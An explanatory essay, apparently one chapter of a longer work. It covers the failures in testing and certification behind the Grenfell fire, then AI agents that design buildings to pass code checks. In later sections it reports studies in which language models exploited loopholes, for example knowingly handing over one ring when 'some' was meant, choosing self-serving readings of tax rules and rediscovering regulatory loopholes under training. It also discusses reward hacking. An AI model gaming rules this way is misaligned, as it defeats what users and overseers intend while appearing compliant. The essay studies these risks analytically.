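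Much of the industry went on treating the guidance as the law. Section 7 of the Building Act 1984 encouraged this, because a builder accused of breaking the regulations could cite compliance with the guidance as evidence in their favor. Moore-Bick and colleagues think some people may have used this protection cynically, but that many more simply felt comfortable with definite rules.

### Class 0, limited combustibility and filler

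By 2013 the guidance offered two routes for a building over 18 meters tall. The designer could choose products with the right ratings, which meant Class 0 or European Class B for the outer surface and "limited combustibility" for the insulation. Or a laboratory could build a section of the complete wall and set fire to it.

| Test | What the laboratory does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
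| Surface tests (BS 476, parts 6 and 7) | Heats the front of flat samples and shields the edges | Class 0 |
| Furnace test (BS 476, part 11) | Puts a small sample in a furnace at 750 °C | Limited combustibility |
| Single burning item test | Lights a 30-kilowatt burner, like a burning wastepaper bin, in a corner lined with the product | European classes A2 to D |
| Large-scale test (BS 8414) | Burns a stack of timber, peaking at about 3,000 kilowatts, under a wall at least 8 meters high | Approval of that particular wall |

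Class 0 became less clear as the government revised it. Under the national regulations of 1965, a product with a combustible base could qualify if a non-combustible layer at least 3.2 mm thick covered its exposed face. The aluminum on the Grenfell panels was less than a sixth as thick. In 1972 the government replaced the thickness rule with tests that a surface and the material bonded to it had to pass together. In 1985 it dropped the explicit requirement that they pass together and let "the surface of a composite product" qualify, so a reader could conclude that an aluminum surface was good enough whatever lay behind it.

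Even a laboratory that tested the whole panel could miss the danger. In one of the surface tests, the aluminum can shield the polyethylene from the flame, so the plastic melts and flows away without igniting, and the instruments record little extra heat. The other surface test developed from wartime experiments on corridors lined with wallboard, and Class 0 was mainly a standard for internal walls and ceilings. Anthony Burd, one of the officials responsible for the guidance, could not tell the inquiry why the government had applied Class 0 to the outside of buildings.

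The phrase "filler material" came from an attempt to close the gap. In January 2005, a fire at The Edge, a 19-story block in Salford, climbed from a second-floor balcony to the top of the building in ten minutes. The cladding panels had polystyrene cores. Burd and his colleague Brian Martin considered extending the limit on combustibility from insulation to "any other material" in the wall's ventilated cavities, but decided this would rule out too many acceptable products. The guidance published in 2006 instead covered "any insulation product, filler material (not including gaskets, sealants and similar) etc."

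Both men later said that "filler" included the core of a cladding panel. But the word had no settled meaning in the industry, and it appeared under the heading "Insulation Materials/Products". They had added it late, without consulting anyone, and Martin did not explain it to people in the industry until March 2016. The inquiry concluded that an ordinary reader would not have understood it to cover the polyethylene in the Grenfell panels. The same revision removed a warning that a wall could be dangerous even if its surface had the right rating.

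The government already had evidence against Class 0. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended replacing it with a large-scale test and warned against waiting for a fatal fire before acting. In 2001 the government had the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a privatized former government laboratory, test a full-size wall with polyethylene-cored panels. The panels had a Class 0 surface but burned violently. The government did not publish the result or warn builders. Burd and Martin believed that using such panels on tall buildings was illegal, and Martin could not explain why the guidance seemed to allow it.

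### One panel, two results

The panels on Grenfell Tower were Reynobond 55 PE, made in France by Arconic. Installers could rivet the panels flat to a frame, or a fabricator could fold them into the form used on Grenfell Tower, shallow trays called cassettes that hung on hidden rails.

In December 2004 a French laboratory put both versions through the single burning item test. The riveted panels reached Class B. The laboratory stopped the test on the cassettes after 850 seconds because they were releasing heat at more than 400 kilowatts, over 13 times the output of the burner. To fold a panel into a cassette, a fabricator has to cut grooves that expose more of the core, and the finished cassette can trap melted plastic.

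Arconic treated the bad result as a fluke, did not repeat the test at the time, and told customers that the product was Class B in either form. The good result, for the riveted panels, was also suspect, because Claude Wehrle, who handled the product's certification, wrote in a 2016 email that Arconic had got them through by "arranging" the test. The inquiry could not establish exactly what he meant, and he declined to give evidence in person.

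To sell the panels widely in Britain, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses construction products for a fee. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that Arconic sent the BBA the test result for riveted panels but deliberately withheld the result for cassettes, although its contract required it to disclose all its test data. The surface tests it supplied were on a different version of the panel, which had a fire-retardant core.

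In January 2008 the BBA issued the certificate, which covered both ways of fixing the panels without distinguishing between them. The BBA declared that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", though nobody had shown it any test in which the polyethylene version met that standard. A pass for one core and a pass for one fixing thus became a general statement about all the panels. Arconic sent the certificate to Grenfell Tower's cladding contractor in April 2014.

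Arconic's managers had good reason to take the danger seriously. At a trade event in 2007, a consultant asked what responsibility a supplier would have if a building clad in polyethylene-cored panels caught fire and killed 60 to 70 people. Arconic's marketing manager included the question in his trip report and suggested working out the cost of selling only the fire-retardant version.

Arconic argued at the inquiry that designers have to make sure a product suits their building, and it has since denied misleading anyone or selling an unsafe product. The argument about designers is partly right, but a designer can't take account of a test result the manufacturer has hidden.

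### Insulation and the large-scale test

The foam insulation used on Grenfell Tower could not meet the standard for limited combustibility, so its makers relied on the large-scale test. A pass in that test applies only to the exact wall design tested.

Kingspan, whose K15 foam made up a small part of the insulation on the tower, used one successful wall test from 2005 to sell K15 for tall buildings in general, according to Inside Housing. In December 2007 another wall containing K15 failed disastrously. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the foam had kept burning after the fire source was out. As Kingspan wanted, the official report stated only that the wall as a whole had not met the criteria. In 2020 Kingspan withdrew several test reports because the K15 in those tests did not represent the product it was selling.

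Celotex made most of the tower's insulation, a foam called RS5000, and wanted a share of Kingspan's market. Its first test wall failed in February 2014. For the second, in May, it added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards. A wall fails the test if a sensor five meters above the fire opening records a temperature rise of more than 600 °C for 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. Well-placed boards can keep the temperature down at the sensors without making the foam safer. The second wall passed, and the test report left out the boards. The inquiry found that the manager of BRE's test hall knew about them and had advised Celotex on improving its wall. He denied this.

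Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a membership body for council building inspectors, then certified that RS5000 "can be termed a material of limited combustibility" and was suitable for use above 18 meters. Inside Housing points out that this was untrue. Celotex did not ask for a correction.

Celotex has replied that the staff involved have left and that, after the fire, the wall passed a repeat test without the extra boards. This suggests that it might have passed honestly in 2014. The repeat test is weak evidence about Grenfell Tower, because the test wall had fiber-cement panels over the foam, while the tower had polyethylene-cored ones. Kingspan has admitted serious failings in its British insulation business but says they did not cause the disaster. The inquiry did find that the cladding panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, but it criticized Kingspan for helping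 to create a market in which dishonest claims about insulation were profitable.

### The organizations that checked the products

BRE ran the only laboratory in Britain accredited to do the large-scale test. It did not properly identify the materials customers delivered or make sure each test wall matched its drawings. It also had not trained its test hall manager in how to stay independent of customers.

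The BBA certified K15 as Class 0 in 2008 without seeing any test data for it, and for years let Kingspan largely dictate the certificate's statements about fire. In the certificate, the BBA told designers who wanted to use K15 on a tall building to consult Kingspan. At LABC, the people preparing certificates often didn't understand the large-scale test, or the difference between a Class 0 surface and a material of limited combustibility.

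The inquiry regards the BBA and LABC as victims of dishonest manufacturers, but thinks rigorous procedures would have protected them. It traces the BBA's problem to a conflict of interest, because the BBA had to attract manufacturers as customers and also decide whether their claims were true. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which oversees such bodies, did little to correct this. Its assessors watched only one of BRE's large-scale tests between 2008 and 2016. The service has accepted that its systems needed improvement, and LABC has accepted that its approval scheme failed for both foams.

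### Why a passed test stopped showing that a product was safe

Nobody can burn a finished tower to find out whether its walls are safe, so a test on a sample has to replace the real fire. This works if products that do well in the test also do well on buildings. There was some evidence that products meeting the British Class 0 rating usually did. In research for the government in 2000, the testing company Warringtonfire compared British and European ratings and found that of 35 products that met Class 0, 31 reached European Class B or better, while one reached only Class E.

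A designer picking from those 35 at random would have had about a 1 in 9 chance of choosing a product below Class B. But manufacturers don't develop products at random; they look for something light, cheap and easy to shape that will pass. A thin metal skin over plastic suits those aims very well when the test heats only the front. As more manufacturers design products to pass a test, its past record becomes a less reliable guide to the products that now pass it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

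Choosing which test results to report has a similar effect. Suppose a product passes one time in five. If the manufacturer tests it five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A certifier who sees only the pass can't distinguish this product from one that passes every time.

The large-scale test was much better than Class 0 at revealing dangerous walls, but Celotex still got a misleading result from it. A test result is good evidence only if the certifier also knows about the failed tests and someone independent has confirmed that the sample matches what the factory sells.

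### Dishonesty and honest mistakes

The inquiry found dishonesty in only a few cases, mainly among the manufacturers. It blamed most of the errors in the refurbishment on incompetence, carelessness and people failing to take responsibility. The organization managing the tower wanted to keep costs down, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone making those decisions knew their possible consequences.

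Even specialists misunderstood Class 0. In 1991 a fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an 11-story block near Liverpool with reinforced plastic cladding rated Class 0. BRE's investigators seem to have assumed that Class 0 meant the panels couldn't burn, and their report did not discuss how much the panels had contributed to the fire. The inquiry found no evidence that officials deliberately suppressed the results of the 2001 test, and thinks they shelved the results and then forgot them.

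A fire like this one could have happened even if manufacturers had been honest. In 1997 an earlier Arconic panel with a polyethylene core passed both surface tests, so a company could have sold a dangerous Class 0 panel without making a false statement. But by concealing the test result for the cassettes, Arconic removed one of the best chances of stopping this particular cladding. The BBA could hardly have given the cassettes the same rating as the riveted panels if it had seen that result.

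### What has changed

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 meters tall, and from existing ones when builders replace the walls. With some exceptions, materials must now reach European Class A2 or better. In one of the tests for that class, a metal skin protects a combustible core much less, because the laboratory grinds a sample to powder, burns it in oxygen and measures all the heat it releases. The result must be below 3 megajoules per kilogram, and polyethylene releases about 46. A later rule prohibits metal panels with plain polyethylene cores on buildings of any height.

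In 2002, the government planned to keep the British classes alongside the European ones for about three years. Class 0 remained a standard for tall buildings until after the fire, and the government removed the remaining British reaction-to-fire classes from the guidance in March 2025. It is due to remove the separate British ratings for fire resistance, which measure how long a wall or door holds back a fire, in 2029.

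The Building Safety Act 2022 created a new regulator for tall residential buildings. Since October 2023, developers have needed its approval before they start building and again before residents move in. Approvals have often taken far longer than the regulator's target of 12 weeks. In January 2026, the government separated the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive.

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator should certify products, and that manufacturers should have to give it their full testing history. In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 recommendations, some only in principle. It did not want the regulator to certify products itself, because it thought this would create a new conflict of interest.

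Removing old cladding has been slow. The previous government announced plans in 2022 to speed up the work, but a large fire in Dagenham, east London, in August 2024 showed that the danger remained, as DW's *UK* reported. By late 2025, builders had finished work on only about a third of the tall and medium-height blocks known to have unsafe cladding. The criminal investigation has also taken years. In 2024 it covered 19 organizations and 58 individuals, with no charges expected before late 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*.

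### Stricter rules or better judgment

Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE who reviewed the system for the government after the fire, did not recommend a ban in her final report of May 2018. She wanted the law to set outcomes and make named people responsible for achieving them, because she thought detailed rules encourage people to do the minimum and look for ways around them. Survivors, many MPs and the Royal Institute of British Architects wanted a ban, although in the 1950s the institute had favored making only the broad requirements compulsory.

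The best argument for the ban is that the existing legal requirement depended on judgment, and the judgment was poor. The requirement was already enough to reject the Grenfell panels, because a wall that spreads fire up a tower does not resist it adequately. But too few people in the industry knew enough to see this, and those who relied on a certificate had little reason to look further. The ban requires less judgment, because a building inspector can apply it without predicting how a wall will burn.

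This kind of rule also treats a 17-meter building very differently from a 19-meter one, and it keeps structural timber out of the outer walls of tall blocks even if a fire engineer can show that a particular design is safe. Martin and Burd had worried about these side effects when they dropped the words "any other material" in 2005. The 2018 regulations partly solved the problem by listing exempt components, such as seals and gaskets. A list is better than a vague word like "filler", and the officials could have adopted one in 2005.

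The case for a ban seems strong for a danger as well understood as combustible cladding. Bans are a weaker model for the whole system, because rule writers can't list hazards in products that nobody has invented yet. The inquiry also wanted more competent judgment, so it recommended legal recognition and regulation of fire engineers, and a clear warning throughout the guidance that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

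## AI agents that design buildings to code

Researchers are now building AI systems that design structures to pass particular code checks, just as cladding manufacturers developed products to pass particular fire tests. Several teams published such systems in 2026. One team also tested its designs on checks not used in the design process, and most failed at least one.

### A language model corrected by a solver

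A language model can describe a sensible-looking beam yet be unable to calculate reliably how much it will sag. Luo and colleagues therefore connected a language model to two conventional programs. The model proposes dimensions and materials, a solver calculates stresses and deflections, and a code checker compares them with the limits. If a beam sags 21% more than the code allows, the checker returns that figure with an instruction to deepen the beam or choose a stronger material. The model then tries again, up to ten times.

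The team tested this on 44 cases, which included beams, trusses and frames of two to four stories. When the model had only one try, 56.8% of its designs complied. Giving it tools or dividing the work among several AI agents did not change that figure. With the checker's corrections, 98.6% complied. The six failures in 440 runs were all frames with an unsuitable layout, which the system could not fix by resizing the members. It reported them as noncompliant and left the decision to the engineer.

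Once a design complies, the system generates three variations and picks the one with the best overall score for safety, economy and efficiency. The final designs used about 5.8% less material than the one-try designs, but the lowest safety factor in each design, averaged over all the cases, fell much more, from about 10.4 to 6.7. Since the weak designs became stronger, the designs that already complied must have lost more than this on average. A factor of 6.7 is still generous, but it is an average, so some designs may only just pass.

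The system has rules that forbid smaller members when the safety score is low. When the team removed these rules in a test on nine cases, every design still complied and the scores hardly changed, so the model did not seem to be trading safety for economy. But the test was small, the scoring is partly subjective, and no registered engineers compared the designs.

### How Vibe Building works

*Vibe Building*, by Jiang and colleagues, covers the design of whole reinforced-concrete buildings. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which people accept whatever program an AI writes as long as it runs. The paper's benchmark contains 3,577 buildings, from a few stories to very tall towers, under six families of codes: Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian and New Zealand.

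Most of the checks inside the design loop concern the stiffness of the building as a whole. They limit *story drift* (how far each floor shifts sideways relative to the one below), how much the building twists, and how much softer one story may be than its neighbors. The full formula for a design's margin on check *j* covers lower limits as well as upper ones:

ρ*ⱼ* = *s*ⱼ (limⱼ − *q*ⱼ) / |limⱼ|

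Here *q* is the calculated quantity, lim is the code's limit, and *s* is +1 for an upper limit and −1 for a lower one. Suppose a code requires a quantity to be at least 2.0 and the solver finds 1.9. The margin is −(2.0 − 1.9)/2.0, or −0.05, so the design fails. The loop uses only the sign of each margin, so passing by 0.1% counts the same as passing by 30%.

A conventional program, not the language model, chooses the column width from 45 options between 0.30 and 2.50 meters. It tries the widest first, and if that passes, it tries one halfway down the range. It keeps halving the range until it finds the narrowest width that passes, which takes at most six steps. This works as long as widening the columns never turns a pass into a failure.

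If even the widest column fails, the language model chooses a bigger change, such as adding a shear wall or a concrete core, and the program searches again. After three such changes or 15 runs of the solver, the system reports that it has found no compliant design.

In the first experiment, three checks were held out, meaning that they tested the finished design and the designing system could not optimize against them. The first subjected the design to a recorded earthquake, chosen and scaled to suit the site, and measured story drift. The second applied recorded or simulated gusts of wind. The third was the clause that requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. In a second experiment, the team moved the beam clause into the design loop and kept the other two checks held out.

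### One missing clause

The main test used 130 buildings that need an extra core or wall, because nearly every system could solve the easier ones and none could solve the hardest. The system designed each building three times, which made 390 designs. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model:

| Check | Designs that passed, beam clause outside the loop | Designs that passed, beam clause inside the loop |
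|---|---|---|
| Code checks in the loop | 91.28% | 61.54% |
| Held-out earthquake check | 60.77% | 51.79% |
| Held-out wind check | 70.00% | 53.59% |
| Beam clause | 46.41% | 61.54% |
| Everything | 35.64% | 45.38% |

A design that failed the code checks in the loop counts as failing the others too.

When the loop did not check the beam clause, it accepted 356 designs, and 217 of them failed at least one of the other checks. About half broke the beam clause, because the program makes beams deeper as columns get wider. With columns six meters apart, center to center, a 1.40-meter column comes with a beam 1.12 meters deep and leaves a clear span of 4.60 meters, or 4.1 times the depth. With a 1.45-meter column, the ratio drops to 3.9, which breaks the clause. The program widens the columns before the language model can add a core or wall, so the columns often ended up too wide. An engineer looking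 at a drawing would probably have noticed such short, deep beams.

Jiang and colleagues then made the program limit beam depth and column width before each calculation. Many designs had passed only because they had thick columns and deep beams, so the loop now accepted only 240. Of those, 177 also passed every other check, up from 139, and 63 failed at least one, down from 217. The designs also used about 10% less concrete.

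This is a clear improvement even though the headline pass rate is lower. An engineer knows to step in when the system reports that it can't find a compliant design, but nobody has a reason to check a bad design that the system accepts.

The share of accepted designs that passed the checks still outside the loop also rose, from 67% to 84% for earthquakes and from 77% to 87% for wind. This may be because the system could no longer make up for a poor layout with thick columns. Even so, about a quarter of the accepted designs failed at least one of these two checks.

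Other AI systems had similar trouble. With each of three other language models in the original loop, 24% to 28% of designs passed every check. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 31% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with access to the same solver.

### Search without a language model

On a separate set of 59 buildings, Jiang and colleagues compared their agent with programs that searched through member sizes without a language model. Both found compliant designs for 98.31% of the buildings, so the language model did not improve compliance on these simpler problems.

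The agent's designs used 5.66% more concrete than those from exhaustive search, but 72.41% of them passed the held-out wind check, compared with only 19% to 31% of the search programs' designs. One would expect this if the cheapest design that satisfies a list of checks has little strength or stiffness to spare for anything else. The search programs also used nearly all of the solver runs they were allowed, while the agent needed little more than half.

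It isn't clear how much the agent gained from the extra concrete and how much from putting it in better places. The extra concrete did not protect against every kind of failure. On the same 59 buildings, 126 of the agent's 174 compliant designs broke the beam clause when that clause was outside the loop, a worse record than any of the four coding agents in the comparison had.

### A language model as the judge

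A solver takes time to run, and a language model can give an opinion on a design without one. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having a language model decide whether each design complied. They gave it the building's description, the code limits and the dimensions, but none of the solver's results.

In 180 attempts on 60 buildings, the language-model judge accepted 89 designs, but the solver found that 52 of them (58%) were noncompliant. A stronger language model accepted 72 designs, of which 41 were noncompliant. The first judge's mistaken objections also led the system to fix the wrong things, so it produced only 37 designs that were both accepted and compliant, compared with 140 when the solver judged compliance.

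The solver made no mistakes by this measure, but only because its own results defined compliance. The comparison also put the language model judge at a disadvantage, since even a human engineer could not reliably tell from a list of dimensions how far a tall building will sway. The British Board of Agrément made a similar mistake when it gave insulation a fire rating without seeing test data. The experiment shows that a judge needs the calculations, but it didn't test how well a language model would do with them.

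### What a failed check means

The designs failed because the system had optimized them for an incomplete list of checks. A conventional program with a fixed procedure chose the columns that broke the beam clause. The language model received a summary of the building, the current design choices and a list of failed checks, which did not include the beam clause. Nothing in these results suggests that an AI system was trying to get around the code.

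A design fails the earthquake check if a floor would shift further than the code allows in one recorded earthquake. That doesn't necessarily mean the building would collapse, and another recording might give a different result. The wind check uses the codes' own wind pressures, which may include unstated safety margins, so some of the designs that failed it might do well in real storms. The team did not put designs by human engineers through the same checks, so we can't tell from the results whether an engineering firm would have done better.

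Even a design that passes every check may be unsafe. The held-out checks use the same physical model of the building as the loop. If that model treats the joints as stiffer than they are, for example, every check will underestimate the sway. The earthquake and wind calculations also assume that the structure always springs back and that the load comes from one direction. The codes limit how heavily a column may be compressed, but the team left this check out because its software did not provide the forces in individual members, so a building could in principle pass every check with an overloaded column. No licensed engineer reviewed the designs, which Jiang and colleagues describe as schematic.

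Checking a design against an independent model is a stronger test, and at least one AI design has passed it. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a language model redesigned a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, by changing about 1,650 values in the stent's digital model. Within fifteen simulations, it lowered the quantity it was minimizing by a third. The improvement held up in a separate, more detailed simulation of the stent opening, so a design optimized against one model doesn't have to depend on that model's errors. But this is only one part, and the agent was working on the stent's most strained areas, whereas a program that minimizes concrete removes material until a check stops it.

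Another approach is to calculate the reliability that a code's factors are supposed to provide. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) list 18 earlier engineering systems based on language models and find that none of them targets the reliability index, β. Their own system turns a written description of a structural component into a calculation of β. A conventional solver produces the numbers, and the user confirms the main decisions.

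A design agent could use such a tool to check whether a beam meets the American target of β = 3.0. The usual limits of β would still apply, and the tool would not detect a failure that nobody had thought to include.

### Code checks written by machines

Jiang and colleagues could put the beam clause into the loop because they had turned it into a formula. Someone has to do the same for every other clause a design agent is meant to follow. In automated code checking, a program tests a digital model of a building against the rules. Researchers have worked on this for decades, and language models might now write the programs.

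Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating large language models and knowledge graphs for adaptive design review*, let a designer type a rule in ordinary English. A language model then writes a program that checks the building for it. They tried four rules, five times each:

| Rule | Correct programs out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The span of a concrete beam is less than 20 times its depth | 5 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches (81 cm) wide | 5 |
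| Bathroom doors open outward | 3 |
| Bathroom doors do not hit furniture or plumbing fixtures | 1 |

The model did well when it could look up a few dimensions and compare them, and badly when it had to work out how objects fit together in space. In five of the six failures, the program ran normally but gave wrong answers. This is more dangerous than a crash, because a design agent could keep optimizing a building against a faulty check without anyone noticing. Alnuzha and Bloch therefore have a designer confirm the results before the system stores a new rule. They suggest putting deliberate violations into a test model to see whether the program finds them.

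The beam rule in this test is a simple ratio of span to depth, like the clause that many of Jiang and colleagues' designs broke. A machine can easily check such a rule, so the difficulty of the clause did not cause those failures.

A program that works on one building may also fail on the next. In *Assessing the viability of LLM agents for generating reusable compliance checking functions*, Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann (2026) had an AI agent write programs to check compliance with 16 rules. The agent developed each program on four buildings and received general feedback on the program's results for four more. They then tested the finished programs on another four buildings withheld from the agent.

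Their measure, the *F1 score*, falls with both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect program scores 1. The average was 0.55 on the first four buildings and 0.40 on the unseen ones, where it was only 0.21 for the rules that needed the most geometry. The program for stair riser height, for example, found all three violations in the unseen buildings but also flagged seven compliant elements, for a score of 0.46.

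Some of the failures had mundane causes. The program for slab thickness was perfect on the four feedback buildings but useless on the unseen ones, where the thickness was stored under its German name, *Dicke*. The team had worried that an agent might copy the correct answers into its program instead of writing the rule, so it did not show the agent the answers for the feedback buildings.

These results probably understate what AI can do now. The agent used GLM-4.7, which is well behind the best current models, but it still handled some geometric rules well. Its program for checking the space a wheelchair needs to turn around was perfect on the unseen buildings. The answers it was graded against came from Solibri, a commercial checking program whose exact rules are partly hidden, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of interpretation.

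Even a correct code check is useless if the digital model describes the wrong structure. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 50 standard structural analysis tasks. With general-purpose tools, the models produced a digital structure in 87.0% of attempts, but the structure matched the task in only 25.0% of attempts, and 22.0% succeeded from start to finish. With specialized instructions and tools for structural engineering, the success rate rose to 82.9%, and the best model reached 97.3%. Such instructions and tools can therefore prevent most of these mistakes, at least on standard tasks.

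### Loopholes in written rules

An AI system could also satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The best evidence comes from laws and games, where researchers have tested this directly.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave language models a goal that conflicted with what a user wanted. In one test, they told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible and to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. When the researchers separately asked the model what the user meant, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

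Another test used ambiguous tax laws. Suppose a tax rate applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". The rate would cover an unmarried New Yorker who has donated to charity if "lives in Texas and is married" is read as a single condition, but not if everyone covered must live in Texas. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would change its reading to suit them. In this test and a similar one with the rules of a card game, Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models more inclined to choose whichever reading gave the better outcome.

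The researchers had told the models to pursue these goals, and many human tax advisers would have done the same. Some models, including several trained to reason at length, did not exploit the loopholes, and all of the models are now old. But the ring test shows that a model can know what someone means and still act on a different reading. So a better understanding of what a code's writers intended would not be enough for a design agent whose goal rewarded something else.

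Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, examined whether training alone can lead a model to find loopholes. They built 72 simulated settings with written regulations. For 32 of these, they used real rules, such as a US rule on when company insiders may trade shares, in the wording they had before authorities closed their loopholes.

A small language model, Qwen3-30B, wrote strategies for doing well under each set of rules. A simulator scored the results, and training rewarded the highest-scoring strategies. The instructions did not mention loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the researchers added a rule to close it and continued training. The trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61.25% of the historical fixes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of those fixes.

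The model had much of this ability before the training. The same number of strategies from the untrained model covered 53.75% of the fixes. The model may have read about some of the real cases, which is one reason to be careful with the historical results. The study also included invented regulations, where about a third of the trained model's strategies matched none of the loopholes the researchers had planted. Some of those strategies may exploit new loopholes, but others may just be poor.

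The attempts to close loopholes are more relevant to engineering codes. Liu and colleagues found that new rules often blocked only the obvious version of a strategy, and training then produced subtler ones. Adding the beam clause to the building loop worked much better, probably because the clause sets a precise limit on two dimensions and leaves little room for interpretation.

Neither study tested engineering codes or the strongest current models. Many structural checks are numerical, so a system has less opportunity to reinterpret the wording than it would with a tax law. But codes also allow choices, such as how to classify the braces at Citicorp Center or which of two wind models to use under European rules. A system that only minimized cost would have a reason to try every option and keep the cheapest.

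## Whether a system that designs to the code inherits the judgment behind it

A program that searches for the cheapest compliant building gets its whole standard of acceptable risk from the code. People who worry about much more powerful AI might welcome this, because the program can use the judgment of code committees without knowing anything about what people think. But the committees judged the kinds of buildings that engineers design, and a search program may design other kinds.

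### The case for AI without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged AI safety researchers to work more on powerful AI that contains no human models. They distinguished what people want from the ways people judge whether they have got it, such as approving of something because it looks good. A human model captures these ways of judging, which can be wrong.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Before using it, people test it on invented cities and review the plans. If the AI models trains and traffic but not the reviewers, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also models the reviewers, it may have fitted the plan partly to their tastes and blind spots, so their approval is much weaker evidence that the plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of *independent audits*, and compare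 it to a student preparing for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

They also worry about bugs. As a toy example, suppose a programming mistake reverses the sign of the AI's goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what its makers intended. An AI with a detailed description of human values as its goal could then do people terrible harm, whereas one meant to solve puzzles would just fail to solve them.

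Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious how to get useful work out of an AI without human models. Somebody has to turn a vague wish into a precise task that doesn't require knowledge about people, and written task descriptions usually leave out something people care about.

### The inheritance argument

For more than a century, code committees have turned vague goals, such as keeping buildings from falling down, into precise checks that a program can run. For example, the program must multiply the live load by 1.6. That factor already reflects what people decided about the risk to tenants and the price of steel, so the program can apply their decision without any information about their reasons and without modeling the people themselves.

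Human engineers rely on codes in much the same way an AI would. Few of them could derive the 1.6 load factor, yet their buildings stand up. Through calibration, a code also passes on safety margins and some tolerance for mistakes that nobody wrote down. And because the text is fixed and public, critics can examine it, and a program can't get a requirement relaxed through persuasion, as it might with a human reviewer.

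A code does contain some information about people. An office's specified live load reflects how many people and desks fit in a room, and a door's minimum width reflects the size of a body or a wheelchair. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever made it. But a program can hardly use such information to deceive an inspector, so its presence in the code seems harmless.

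The argument works less well in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer can't classify a failure without predicting what the pilots will do, so the rule is incomplete until someone supplies a model of pilots. Either the design program has its own model, or it inherits the assumptions of the people who supplied one, such as the four-second reaction time behind Boeing's assessment of MCAS.

### The selection argument

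A safety record covers only designs that people have built. When Ellingwood's team calibrated the American load factors, it gave the most weight to the mixes of loads it thought most common. No committee has examined every design that would pass its checks. Most of those designs would never occur to an engineer, and a committee has no reason to protect against them.

An optimizer chooses among compliant designs differently from engineers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training language models. Developers fit a scoring model to people's ratings of sample answers, then train the language model to get high scores. The trained model may give answers that were rare or absent among the samples, so there is little evidence that the scores are meaningful for those answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that, with strong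 enough optimization, a model can learn to systematically exploit a small flaw in the scoring.

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1% of all compliant designs have a weakness that the code does not check, and these designs are always cheaper than the sound ones. A program that generates *N* compliant designs at random and keeps the cheapest will end up with a weak one unless all *N* are sound:

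chance of a weak design = 1 − 0.99^*N*

The result is very different if the weakness has nothing to do with cost:

| Designs compared | Weak designs always the cheapest | Weak designs scattered through the cheapest tenth | Weakness unrelated to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 10% | 1% |

In the extreme case, the program is more likely than not to choose a weak design once it compares 69 designs that pass the code. The code is equally good by the usual measure in all three cases, because 99% of passing designs are sound.

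The middle case is probably more realistic. The weak designs are all fairly cheap, but so are many sound ones. Among the cheapest tenth of designs, one in ten is weak, so the risk rises tenfold and then stops rising, however long the program searches.

Real programs don't draw designs at random. A thousand variations on one frame are not independent chances to find a weakness, because if the frame is sound, all the variations may be sound too. More search can even help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that select answers with an imperfect score, and lists four ways true quality may change as selection gets stronger. It may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start.

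### When the cheapest designs are weak

The extreme case applies to designs in which protection takes extra material that no check requires. One example is the thickness that keeps a shell from collapsing at a small dent, if the check assumes a perfect shell. Others are the spare steel left by conservative wind rules and the extra connections that stop a local failure from spreading. A search removes this material because none of its measures show a benefit from keeping it.

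Other weaknesses have little to do with cost. A survey may miss a layer of soft soil, or a steel mill may deliver a bad batch. A cheap design is no more likely than an expensive one to have either problem, although it may have less reserve strength when one occurs. The last column of the table matches the chance of such a problem but understates the harm.

A weakness can also make a design more expensive. If weak designs were always the most expensive, choosing the cheaper of two designs would reduce the risk of choosing a weak one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In the Vibe Building tests, the deep beams that broke the held-out clause came with wide columns, which use more concrete. The program chose those beams because of the order in which it tried changes, so the selection argument in its simplest form does not explain that failure. The argument fits the held-out wind check better, since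 the search programs' cheaper designs failed that check far more often than the language-model agent's designs did.

Whether a system inherits the code's judgment also depends on how many choices the designer has. For a hanging rod of a given steel, the only choice is the diameter, and any engineer would pick the cheapest rod that complies. The 1979 calibration calculated β for members designed to the code's requirements, so a program that makes a rod as thin as the code allows stays close to what the committee assumed. The inheritance argument seems right for cases like this.

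The claim that a system inherits the judgment behind a code by designing to it is less convincing for a whole building. Engineers often use one beam size across a floor to simplify ordering and assembly, which leaves many of the beams stronger than they need to be. A program that sizes each beam separately removes this spare strength from the floor, even though every beam still meets the code.

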